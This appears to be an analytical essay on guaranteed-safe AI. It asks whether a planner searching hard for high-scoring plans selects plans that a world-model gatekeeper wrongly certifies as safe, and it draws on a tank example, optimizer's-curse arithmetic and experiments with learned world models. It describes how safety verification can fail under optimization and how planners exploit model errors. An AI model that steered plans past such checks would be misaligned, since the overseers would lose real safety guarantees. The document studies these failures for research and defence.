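# Whether optimization pressure defeats world-model-based guaranteed-safe AI

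## What a world-model guarantee says

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which a powerful AI system may act on the world only under a mathematical guarantee of safety. A checker evaluates the system's output using a formal model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. It lets the output through only if it can establish, within the model, that the outcome will be safe. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a group of research agendas that shared this architecture.

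Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. AI developers mostly judge a model by evaluations, in which they sample its answers to a fixed set of questions, and by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to draw harmful answers out of it. Both methods can find faults, but neither can show that there are none, because users will put the system into situations that the testers never tried. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society holds aircraft and nuclear power plants to a higher standard, and that it should hold AI developers to the same standard above some level of capability.

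The main difficulty with a world-model guarantee is that it holds in a model of the world, and every model has errors. An AI that searches hard for high-scoring plans may find exactly the plans for which the model is wrong. Whether this defeats the approach depends on what the guarantee covers and what it assumes.

### The three components

Suppose an AI writes the valve schedules for a heated tank in a chemical works. One valve admits steam to a heating coil, another lets in cold feed, and a third drains off the product. Each schedule lists how far each valve is open in every minute of an eight-hour shift. The AI's reward is throughput, the number of litres that leave the tank by the end of the shift. Since the product forms faster when the liquid is warm, the schedules with the highest reward keep the liquid hot. The plant's owners have one safety requirement, that the liquid stays below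 50 degrees Celsius everywhere in the tank.

That requirement is the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The reward always increases with throughput, but a schedule that keeps the tank at 45 degrees satisfies the specification as fully as one that keeps it at 20. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the specification itself gives the AI nothing further to optimize. In the tank example, all the pressure towards 50 degrees comes from the reward.

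The world model formally describes what would happen in the world if the plant followed a given plan. Without one, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs, for instance that no schedule opens two particular valves at once. Harm usually depends on outcomes, and to get from valve positions to temperatures the verifier needs a model of how the tank heats and cools. The model must cover whatever affects the temperature, but it can leave out other things, such as the colour of the product. It can express uncertainty with probabilities or with nondeterminism, which means listing several possible outcomes without probabilities, so that a proof must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for human behaviour, which no one can model in a way that is both accurate and easy to inspect.

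The third component, the verifier, is the procedure that proves that a plan meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The strongest result is a proof that the temperature never reaches 50 degrees. The next strongest is a proven upper bound on the probability of failure, such as one in a million. A weaker verifier estimates that probability with a method that is guaranteed to converge on the right answer given unlimited computing time, but the estimate may be off at any particular moment. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need one of the top three grades, which cover proofs, proven upper bounds, and convergent estimates whose remaining error has a known bound.

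### The gatekeeper

The gatekeeper is the component that allows a plan to be carried out only if the plan's proof passes checking. The term comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder. Dalrymple uses it for the whole workflow, including building the model. In the tank example, the workflow goes as follows.

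1. Before any planning starts, engineers and AI assistants write the world model and the specification, and the engineers audit both.
2. The planner, the AI that searches for plans, submits a valve schedule.
3. An AI system trained for proof search looks for a proof that the schedule meets the specification in the world model. If it finds one, it writes the proof out as a certificate.
4. A small checking program goes through the certificate.
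5. If the certificate is valid, the gatekeeper admits the schedule and the valves follow it. If not, a backup policy takes over, with lower performance and a stronger guarantee.

The verifier consists of a proof search and a checking program, and only the checking program has to be trusted. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that an adequate checker takes a few hundred lines of code, which people can write and inspect. The planner may therefore be opaque and the proof-searching AI unreliable, because a bad proof fails the check and the plan is refused.

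This arrangement moves trust to the world model and the specification, since no program can check these against anything more authoritative. Dalrymple calls the audited model the "root of trust" for the whole certification. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis (May 2026), that as AI systems take over more of the proof search, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

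A guarantee can also expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators deploy a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has cleared it again. The tank's schedule runs for eight hours, so its model only needs to be good enough for that long.

### The definition and its third condition

A guaranteed safe AI system, in the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model (or several, or a distribution over them), a safety specification (likewise) and a verifier. It has to meet three conditions:

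1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability, that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, conservatively over-approximate them, that is, allow everything the real system can do and usually more.

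An appendix restates the definition in symbols. A policy π assigns to each history of observations and actions a probability distribution over the next action. A fixed valve schedule is a simple policy that ignores the observations. A world model *m* assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over what happens and what the system observes next. The set has more than one member wherever the model is nondeterministic. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system is guaranteed safe if V(π, *m*) lies within a permissible range. For the tank, ψ(π, *m*) could be the highest probability, among all the distributions the model allows, that some part of the liquid reaches 50 degrees. The permissible range could then be anything below one in a million.

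The formula relates a policy to a model, and no symbol in it stands for the real tank. Only the third condition, which appears in the verbal definition but not in the formal one, ties the model to the world. That condition is demanding, because "all potential future effects" includes a power cut, a blocked pipe and an operator opening a valve by hand, as well as everything the schedule itself does. But it requires over-approximation only "if feasible", so a system could meet the definition with a model that errs in the dangerous direction somewhere, provided that its builders could do no better.

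Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are left implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. At level 2, a machine-learning system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A single system may mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

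The ranking gives little indication of what is achievable. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Machine learning would then have to supply the model. They add that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

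### Wrongly certified plans

Suppose the liquid in the tank starts the shift at 40 degrees, and the world model says that each minute with the steam valve open raises the temperature by 1.5 to 2.2 degrees, without assigning probabilities within that range. A schedule that opens the steam valve for four minutes before the cold feed comes in can then heat the liquid to at most 40 + 4 × 2.2 = 48.8 degrees. If the temperature also stays within the safety limit for the rest of the shift, a proof exists and the gatekeeper admits the schedule. Five minutes of steam could heat the liquid to 51 degrees, which is over the limit, so the gatekeeper refuses that schedule.

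But suppose the engineers measured those heating rates with the drain open. With the drain shut, the liquid around the coil hardly moves and warms by 3 degrees a minute, so a four-minute burst of steam takes it to 52 degrees. The certificate's proof is still valid, and its conclusion is true of the model. The schedule is a wrongly certified plan, meaning a plan that the verifier proves safe in the world model but that breaks the specification in reality.

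An error in the model is not enough for the gatekeeper to approve a dangerous schedule. If the real tank heated more slowly than the model allows, the gatekeeper would refuse some harmless schedules, and the plant would lose only throughput. The error has to make the model underestimate a danger, and a schedule has to run into that error. Even if the model's heating rate is too low, it does no harm as long as every schedule keeps the drain open while the steam is on. The danger therefore depends far less on how many errors the model has than on which ones the submitted plans run into, and the planner chooses those plans.

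The planner compares schedules by throughput. If shutting the drain during heating raises throughput, the planner will tend to submit schedules that do so, even though it has no access to the true heating rate and isn't trying to break the tank.

### The two theses

Both sides agree that if a sound checker accepts the certificate, the plan meets the specification in the model. Neither expects a planner to get a false theorem past such a checker. They disagree about whether the plan will also meet the specification in the world.

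Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification for AI safety, argues that any guarantees will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose onboard software was formally guaranteed to run as designed, though the physical landing on Mars was not guaranteed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a member of the group behind the position paper, quotes him and agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. It argues that they still have value because a claim can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a tank's temperature is below 50 degrees is accurate for every tank that stays below 50.

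Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that the objection applies to every safety strategy, because each one rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can inspect them. This is true, and it is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions to hidden ones, but it does not show that the explicit assumptions hold for the plans a strong search finds.

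In a simple case described by Dalrymple and colleagues, a plan has *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proven safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a schedule of 480 one-minute steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, this is about 95 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but whether the bound holds depends on how ε was estimated. If the engineers estimate it from a year of ordinary schedules, the formula does not ensure that it also applies to the one schedule that the planner picked out of ten million for its throughput.

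The objection and the defence can be stated as two theses. In both, optimization pressure means how strongly a search favours high-scoring plans, measured for example by the number of candidates it compares.

- (a) For any feasible world model, enough optimization pressure yields wrongly certified plans.
- (b) A model that errs only on the safe side has no wrongly certified plans to find, and where a model falls short of this, the search can be limited.

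As stated, (a) has a trivial counterexample. Under a model that allows the tank to heat by 10 degrees a minute, no schedule that uses steam can be certified, because one minute of steam could bring the liquid to 50 degrees. No dangerous schedule is certified, but the heated tank is useless. Both (a) and (b) should therefore be restricted to models under which useful plans can still be certified. Without that restriction, (b) would do little for the proponents if the only models on the safe side were ones that forbid everything.

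The theses also conflict less directly than they seem to. The claim that some useful model errs only on the safe side contradicts (a), but the claim that operators can limit the search is compatible with it. Someone may believe both that enough pressure would break any model and that no one needs to apply that much. To defeat guaranteed safe AI, an opponent must therefore show more than (a). They must show that the pressure that breaks a feasible model is no greater than the pressure that makes the planner worth having.

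The proponents do not claim to withstand unlimited pressure. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the approach to AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, and to domains with a solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The approach does not aim to produce safe chatbots. A heated tank lies well inside those limits, and Ammann lists industrial process control among the possible applications. The tank is therefore a favourable case for (b). If planners could reliably defeat every useful model of a tank, there would be little hope for models of a power grid, but a model that holds up for the tank would not show that models of harder domains do too.

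Any given model therefore has a set of wrongly certified plans. If the set is empty, no search can find such a plan, however long it runs. If the set isn't empty, (a) still requires a reason for the search to end up in it, because a schedule that overheats the tank and yields less throughput than the safe ones would never be submitted. That reason would have to be a connection between a plan's score and the model's errors.

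## Why choosing the best plan can select the model's errors

Such a connection can arise from the way a planner chooses. It compares many plans that would pass the gatekeeper and submits the one with the highest score. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. The world model has some wrongly certified plans.
2. Some of them score higher than the safe plans, meaning the certified plans that also meet the specification in reality.
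3. The planner submits the highest-scoring certified plan it can find.
4. Therefore a planner that searches hard enough will submit a wrongly certified plan.

The conclusion depends on whether "higher" means higher than the average safe plan or higher than the best one. A planner that compared every possible plan would submit a wrongly certified plan only if that plan outscored the best safe one. Real planners compare a limited number of candidates, so their probability of submitting a wrongly certified plan depends on how the scores of safe and wrongly certified plans overlap.

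### Whether the model has such plans

The first premise fails for any sound model, meaning one that errs only on the safe side. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be feasible without being vacuous. The critics' argument does not depend on the commenter being right, since it concerns one model at a time. If nobody has shown that a given model is sound, as with a simulator trained on data, it is reasonable to assume that it wrongly certifies some plans.

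In an online discussion of the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender argues that the model has to predict well only "within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce". But that range grows as the planner searches more options. A planner that compares ten schedules will probably choose one close to what the operators usually do, whereas one that compares a billion may submit a schedule that no operator has ever run.

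### How an error can raise a plan's score

In the tank example, there are at least two ways in which an error in the model could make a plan attractive.

One reason is that the safety limit restricts throughput. The liquid starts at 40 degrees, and the model allows heating of at most 2.2 degrees a minute. With two minutes of steam, the liquid reaches at most 44.4 degrees in the model, and it breaks the 50-degree limit only if the real rate is 5 degrees a minute or more. With four minutes of steam, a real rate of 2.5 is enough. If the planner also opens the valve halfway for a fifth minute, and half the steam gives half the heat, the model's maximum is 49.9 degrees, and a real rate of 2.23 breaks the limit. Warmer liquid yields more product, so the search moves towards schedules like the last one, which reduces the error that the guarantee can tolerate from 2.8 degrees a minute to about 0.02.

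Second, the planner's score may contain information that the model lacks. Suppose the owners train the planner on the plant's production records. Some schedules heat the liquid more than the model predicts, and so yield more product than it predicts. Among the schedules that the model predicts will stay below 50 degrees, those with the highest real output will then tend to be ones whose heat the model underestimates. The owners can prevent this by scoring schedules inside the world model, which predicts no extra product from unpredicted heat, though the pull towards the limit would remain.

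An error can also make a plan less attractive. If the model omits a kind of foaming that both overheats the liquid and ruins the product, a planner trained on real output will learn to avoid the schedules that cause the foaming.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows a simple version of this effect in decision analysis. People who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased (right on average). The winning estimate tends to be high partly because the option is good and partly because the estimate errs upwards.

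*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's overestimate, which is zero on average.

The effect grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's example, in which all options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. With three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54. The same calculation for a million options gives about 4.9.

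Differences between the options' true values weaken the effect, though less than the original paper reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

This selection effect is also weaker when all the options share the same errors. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

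The same distinction applies to a world model. If the thermometer that supplied the model's data reads one degree low, the model is wrong by one degree for every schedule. That error can break a guarantee, but comparing more schedules does not make it larger. A search can select only those errors that differ between schedules, like the one that appears when the drain is shut.

### Goodhart's law

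Such effects are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to safety specifications. A stand-in for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it under optimization, so they conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the AI is a strong planner. The same reasoning applies to the world model, because the predicted temperature is a stand-in for the real one.

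Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can escape this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, nevertheless treats it as the easiest kind to overcome. Its remedy is Bayesian: combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand, which makes extreme estimates less extreme. Smith and Winkler recommend the same correction, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. The plant's records might provide them for a familiar schedule, but the engineers would have to guess for a schedule unlike any in the records.

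Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous for a world model. The measure tracks the goal in the region people have observed, but the search leaves that region. One cause is a model that is too simple. If engineers fit a straight line to heating rates measured between 20 and 40 degrees, they may miss a curve that matters at 49. Another cause is a change of regime, where the process works differently. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, whose relation to height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. The tank with its drain shut is similar, because the liquid around the coil stops moving. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid this kind of failure and that "optimizing too hard" leads to atypical ones.

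In causal Goodhart, an action changes the relationship the measure relied on. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a builder who uses a wind model to place windmills and puts up so many that they alter the wind. A planner's schedules are also actions, so this can happen in the tank. If the engineers infer the liquid's temperature from the outlet pipe, a schedule that cools the pipe makes their estimate too low.

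Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when training optimizes heavily for a learned score, set it aside because the models studied were too weak for adversarial strategies. The critics' argument doesn't depend on adversarial Goodhart, because regressional and extremal failures require only selection and can therefore affect a planner that has no intention of deceiving the gatekeeper.

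### Measuring the search

The simplest measure of optimization pressure is *n*, the number of certified plans that the planner compares before submitting the best one. But a neural network trained to maximize throughput may write a single schedule directly, without comparing plans. For such a planner, one can measure how far its choices lie from a base distribution, such as the schedules that human operators would write. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a plan's probability under the planner and its probability under the base distribution, averaged over the planner's choices.

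The two measures agree where both apply. If the planner draws *n* plans from the base distribution and keeps the best, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, provided there are no ties. This is about 8.5 bits for a thousand candidates and 38 bits for a trillion. The number of bits doesn't depend on which plans the planner favours. A 38-bit search for the coolest schedules is as strong as a 38-bit search for the most productive ones, but only the second pushes the planner towards the temperature limit.

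### A worked example

Suppose that a share *f* = 0.001 of the certified plans in the base distribution is wrongly certified. The scores of the safe plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of the wrongly certified plans follow a normal distribution with mean *d* and the same standard deviation, so *d* is the average advantage of a wrongly certified plan. The planner draws *n* plans independently and submits the one with the highest score. The probability that this plan is wrongly certified is

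P(*n*) = *n* *f* ∫ φ(*x* − *d*) [(1 − *f*) Φ(*x*) + *f* Φ(*x* − *d*)]ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative probability, and the integral runs over all scores *x*. Any of the *n* plans may be the winner, which gives the factor *n*. The winner is wrongly certified with probability *f* and has score *x* with density φ(*x* − *d*), and the bracket is the probability that each of the other plans scores less than *x*.

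The table gives numerical values of the integral. Its last column covers a variant in which wrongly certified plans have the same average score as safe ones but twice the standard deviation.

| Candidates compared | *d* = −1 | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | Same average, double spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.0025% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 10⁶ | 0.0005% | 0.1% | 7.6% | 99.5% |
| 10⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 22% | over 99.9% |
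| 10¹² | 0.00005% | 0.1% | 45% | over 99.9% |

When *d* = 0, a plan's score is unrelated to whether its certificate is wrong, and the risk is 0.1 per cent however many plans the planner compares. When *d* = −1, the risk falls as *n* grows. When *d* = 1, the risk rises with *n* and passes one half at about four trillion candidates. Searching more plans amplifies the effect of any link between a plan's payoff and the model's errors. If *f* is zero, the risk is zero for every *n*, because *f* multiplies the integral.

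The rise occurs because wrongly certified plans are rare overall but more common among high-scoring plans. For *d* = 1, the odds that a plan with score *x* is wrongly certified are about 0.001 × e^(*x* − 1/2), so each extra point multiplies the odds by 2.7. The best of a thousand plans typically scores a little over 3, and the best of a trillion about 7.

The last column may be the most worrying for proponents, because checking average scores would reveal nothing wrong. Errors could have this effect if they made some plans much better and others much worse. In a related result, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimizing a measure backfires depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless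 for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and long tails favour the strong case.

The example's figure of 45 per cent depends on scores seven standard deviations above the mean, but real scores have ceilings. A pump, for instance, can deliver only so many litres in a shift. Suppose that the ceiling is a score of 3, that every plan which would score higher gets exactly 3, and that the planner picks at random among ties. Then the risk for *d* = 1 levels off at about 1.7 per cent, however large *n* becomes. A ceiling on the reward thus reduces optimization pressure in the same way as a specification that can be fully satisfied. Experiments with planners and learned models address how large *d* is for real planners.

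Changing what the planner maximizes can also reverse the link. Ben-Haim describes a rule called robust-satisficing, which sets an acceptable value and picks the option that would still reach it under the largest error in the estimates. For the tank, the owners could set a required number of litres and have the planner choose, among the schedules that deliver it, the one that stays safe under the largest error in the heating rate. The planner would then favour two minutes of steam over four and a half whenever two were enough. But it would still use the world model to calculate how much error each schedule tolerates, so a schedule could also be chosen because the model overstates its tolerance.

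### Why an error rate from typical plans does not transfer

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound on the effect of model error now needs re-examining. The bound is (1 − ε)ᵀ, where ε is the error probability per step and T is the number of steps. (They write *n* for the number of steps, but here *n* is the number of candidates.) For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.905.

The bound comes from multiplying the probabilities that the model is right at each step, given that it was right at all earlier steps, so the errors do not have to be independent. But each factor has to be valid for the plan the system carries out, and an ε measured on other plans may not be valid for that one.

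Suppose the tank's model is wrong exactly when the steam is on and the drain is shut. The engineers check a year of ordinary shifts and find that this happened in one minute out of every thousand, so they set ε to 0.001. For a 100-minute schedule, the formula then gives at least a 90.5 per cent chance that the model holds throughout. A planner finds that shutting the drain raises throughput and submits a schedule with ten minutes of steam, all with the drain shut. The model will be wrong in ten of the hundred minutes. The engineers measured ε correctly, but on schedules that nobody had selected for throughput.

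Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point against testing. They say that if a driverless car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers, for example, may start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will shift. An ε estimated from past records comes from an empirical test of the world model, so their warning applies to it too. A planner makes a shift more likely because its search favors unusual plans whenever they score higher.

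A defender could reply that ε is meant as a degree of belief, since the argument concerns what "we should believe" about a policy. In that case, the belief has to take account of how the plan was chosen. In the worked example with *d* = 1, someone who knows only that a plan is certified should put the risk at 0.1 per cent, but should raise that to 22 per cent after learning that the plan beat a billion others.

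One repair is to multiply the risk bound by the number of plans compared. Keeping the best of *n* plans makes no plan more than *n* times as probable as it was in the base distribution, so the risk is at most *n* times *f*. Quantilizers, which limit how hard a planner searches, rely on a similar cap. This bound is safe but hard to verify. To keep the risk below one in a thousand after a million comparisons, *f* must be below one in a billion. To show that by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers would need about three billion ordinary schedules without a single failure. A plant with three shifts a day would take more than two million years to run them. Running the schedules in the world model instead would not help, since the purpose of the test is to find that model's errors.

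The other repair is to use an ε that holds for every plan the planner could submit. The formula is then valid as it stands, because the bound covers whichever plan is selected. Records of past shifts cannot provide such an ε, since they cover only the schedules people chose to run. The engineers would have to derive it from the process, for instance from the most heat the coil can transfer in a minute at any valve setting.

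## What happens when planners optimize against learned models

Researchers can measure how a plan's score relates to the model's errors when they can carry out the plan and compare the result with the prediction. Most such experiments use learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict the effects of actions. Researchers usually run the plans in a simulator instead of the real world.

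### Early results

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent discovered movements that kept the imitation's monsters from firing. In the most predictable version of the imitation it survived for about 2,090 time steps, but in the real game it lasted about 190, fewer than the roughly 210 of an agent moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random so that the agent could not rely on its faults. With moderate randomness, survival in the real game rose to about 1,090 steps. With still more, it fell to about 750 because the imitation had become too hard to learn from.

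In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Michael Janner and colleagues ran the learned model for only a few steps at a time, starting from states the agent had actually reached, so that errors had little room to build up. Whether such predictions help depends on how fast the model's error grows as the agent departs from the behaviour that produced the data. Under worst-case assumptions about that growth, their analysis favoured not using the model at all, but the growth they measured was slow enough for short runs to help.

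### Longer searches in a fixed model

Testing whether selection itself does harm requires keeping the model fixed and strengthening only the search. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) does this with published world models that turn a camera image into a list of numbers and predict how actions change that list. In a task called Wall, the planner is given an image of the goal and has to move an agent through a door into another room. Using the cross-entropy method, it draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 whose predicted end is closest to the goal, draws 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the plan in the simulator after every round to see how each round changed both the prediction and the actual result.

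Over the 30 rounds, the predicted distance to the goal fell by a factor of 30 to 200, but the real success rate peaked early and then declined. The table gives the results for two navigation tasks (Wall and TwoRoom) and a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The last column gives the share of problems that the plan from round 30 failed, counting only problems that the plan from at least one round solved.

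| Task | Success at the best round | Success at round 30 | Success at round 60 | Solved, then lost by round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 28% | 52% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 75% | 7% |

Tian and colleagues also carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round on Wall. At round 10, on average 85 per cent of the predicted difference in distance between two candidates carried over to their real distances. At round 20, only 44 per cent did. The candidates that survive many rounds are probably all similarly good, so the model's errors have more effect on their ranking, which is how the optimizer's curse arises.

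The researchers traced the error on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the search favoured actions that were too large. Ordinary testing missed this fault because the model's error on held-out recordings looked normal. The search found it, much as a planner might find the tank's faster heating with the drain shut. After the researchers corrected the labels and trained the model further, success after 30 rounds rose to 82 per cent and the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 per cent. Because the dramatic figures for Wall come from one repairable mistake in the data, the losses on the other tasks are a better guide to models without such a mistake.

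Accuracy on recordings can be a poor guide to planning performance in other cases too. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of one world model on TwoRoom. Their single-step prediction errors, as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves, were 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12, and planning with them succeeded in 80, 14 and 26 per cent of cases. The versions differed in several ways at once, so the comparison does not explain why the least accurate one planned best. But a developer choosing by single-step accuracy would not have picked the best model for planning.

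Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent, and in two of those on none. In the worked example's terms, the advantage of wrongly predicted plans was large in some models and close to zero in others. The predictions barely distinguished plans that failed from plans that worked. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted distance scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The end states that the model predicted for failing plans were as close to the training data as real images are.

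Smaller studies suggest the same. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, replayed the same ten commands in 16 situations, then gave the planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement for its next decision only. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of the situations, respectively. In the two that changed from success to failure, the extra rounds had cut the predicted cost by about half or more. Both came from a single scene, so the result illustrates the problem but cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

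Such failures become more likely if the model's errors tend to make plans look better than they are, as they do in some robot models. *DreamTrue* (2026) fed 240 action sequences from four robot policies into models that generate video of the outcome, and compared the videos with a simulator. The baseline models overstated success, most of all for weak policies, because their videos showed completed tasks after failed grasps. A line fitted to their results implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9 per cent of the time. Further training cut the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. *WoVR* (2026) and *HaWMPO* (2026) describe how robot policies that learn inside such a model receive credit for successes that would not occur in reality, and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

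Even an error that all plans share can mislead this kind of search. If the score simply adds the same amount to every plan, the ranking stays the same. But a planner that minimizes distance to a goal works with a different formula. Suppose a plan really ends at *z*, the goal is *g*, and every prediction is off by the same vector *b*. The squared distance that the planner sees is

|*z* + *b* − *g*|² = |*z* − *g*|² + 2*b*·(*z* − *g*) + |*b*|²,

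and the middle term differs between plans. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) found that such an offset matters in practice. Its subject is a method that keeps training the model during use. Applying only the method's correction of the offset to the original model recovered 91 per cent of the gain in planning success.

### Where more planning helped

A search can also become stronger by looking further ahead, and some of the evidence on this favours defenders of guaranteed-safe AI. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on 16 simulated manipulation tasks that take an expert between 16 and 53 control steps. A planner that predicted five steps ahead, acted, and planned again succeeded in 30 per cent of episodes. Predicting 30 steps ahead raised this to 47 per cent with the same amount of computation,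 and to 52 per cent with six times as much. Model errors can accumulate more over 30 steps, but the benefit of predicting as far as the goal outweighed them.

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With five-step predictions, the success rate still fell from 92 per cent when the target was five steps away to 41 per cent when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, the success rate at twenty steps was 40 per cent. These failures came from the planner's score, which rewards closeness to the target even though a robot may first have to move away from it, for example to position its gripper. A decline in planning success therefore does not always mean that the planner has exploited the model.

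*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reached a similar result by changing the score. Planning with a learned estimate of how reachable the goal is succeeded 98 per cent of the time for both near and distant goals. The improvement depended on an accurate model. On another version of the model, whose predictions drifted away from anything in the training data, planning with the learned estimate succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a simple linear score.

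In other experiments, planning further ahead helped only up to a point. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon while keeping the trained model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks, and on three of them performance at 20 steps was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the planner's usual six. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed pendulum, and attributes this to the short horizon and to replanning at every step.

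Training a policy inside a model involves a much longer search than any single planning decision. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trained agents entirely inside learned models of 26 Atari games and concluded that models of the right size are effective substitutes for the real games. This is good evidence that long optimization doesn't always ruin a plan. But a game score averages over many situations, so it would barely change with the kind of rare, severe failure that a safety guarantee is meant to exclude.

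### What the remedies cost

Short horizons limit the effect of model errors, but Alrasheed and colleagues' results show that the planner cannot pursue a goal beyond its horizon unless someone supplies nearer subgoals. With subgoals taken from an expert's demonstration five steps ahead, the success rate of their short-horizon planner rose from 30 to 76 per cent. Success also rose, from 65 to 77 per cent, when the world model only chose among eight actions suggested by a trained robot policy. On a subset of tasks, the benefit stopped growing beyond 16 suggestions.

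Replanning lets the system recover from a bad plan. On Wall, Tian and colleagues stopped each search after ten rounds, and the planner reached 88 per cent success by its second plan. But replanning can only fix reversible mistakes, and a gatekeeper exists mainly to prevent irreversible ones.

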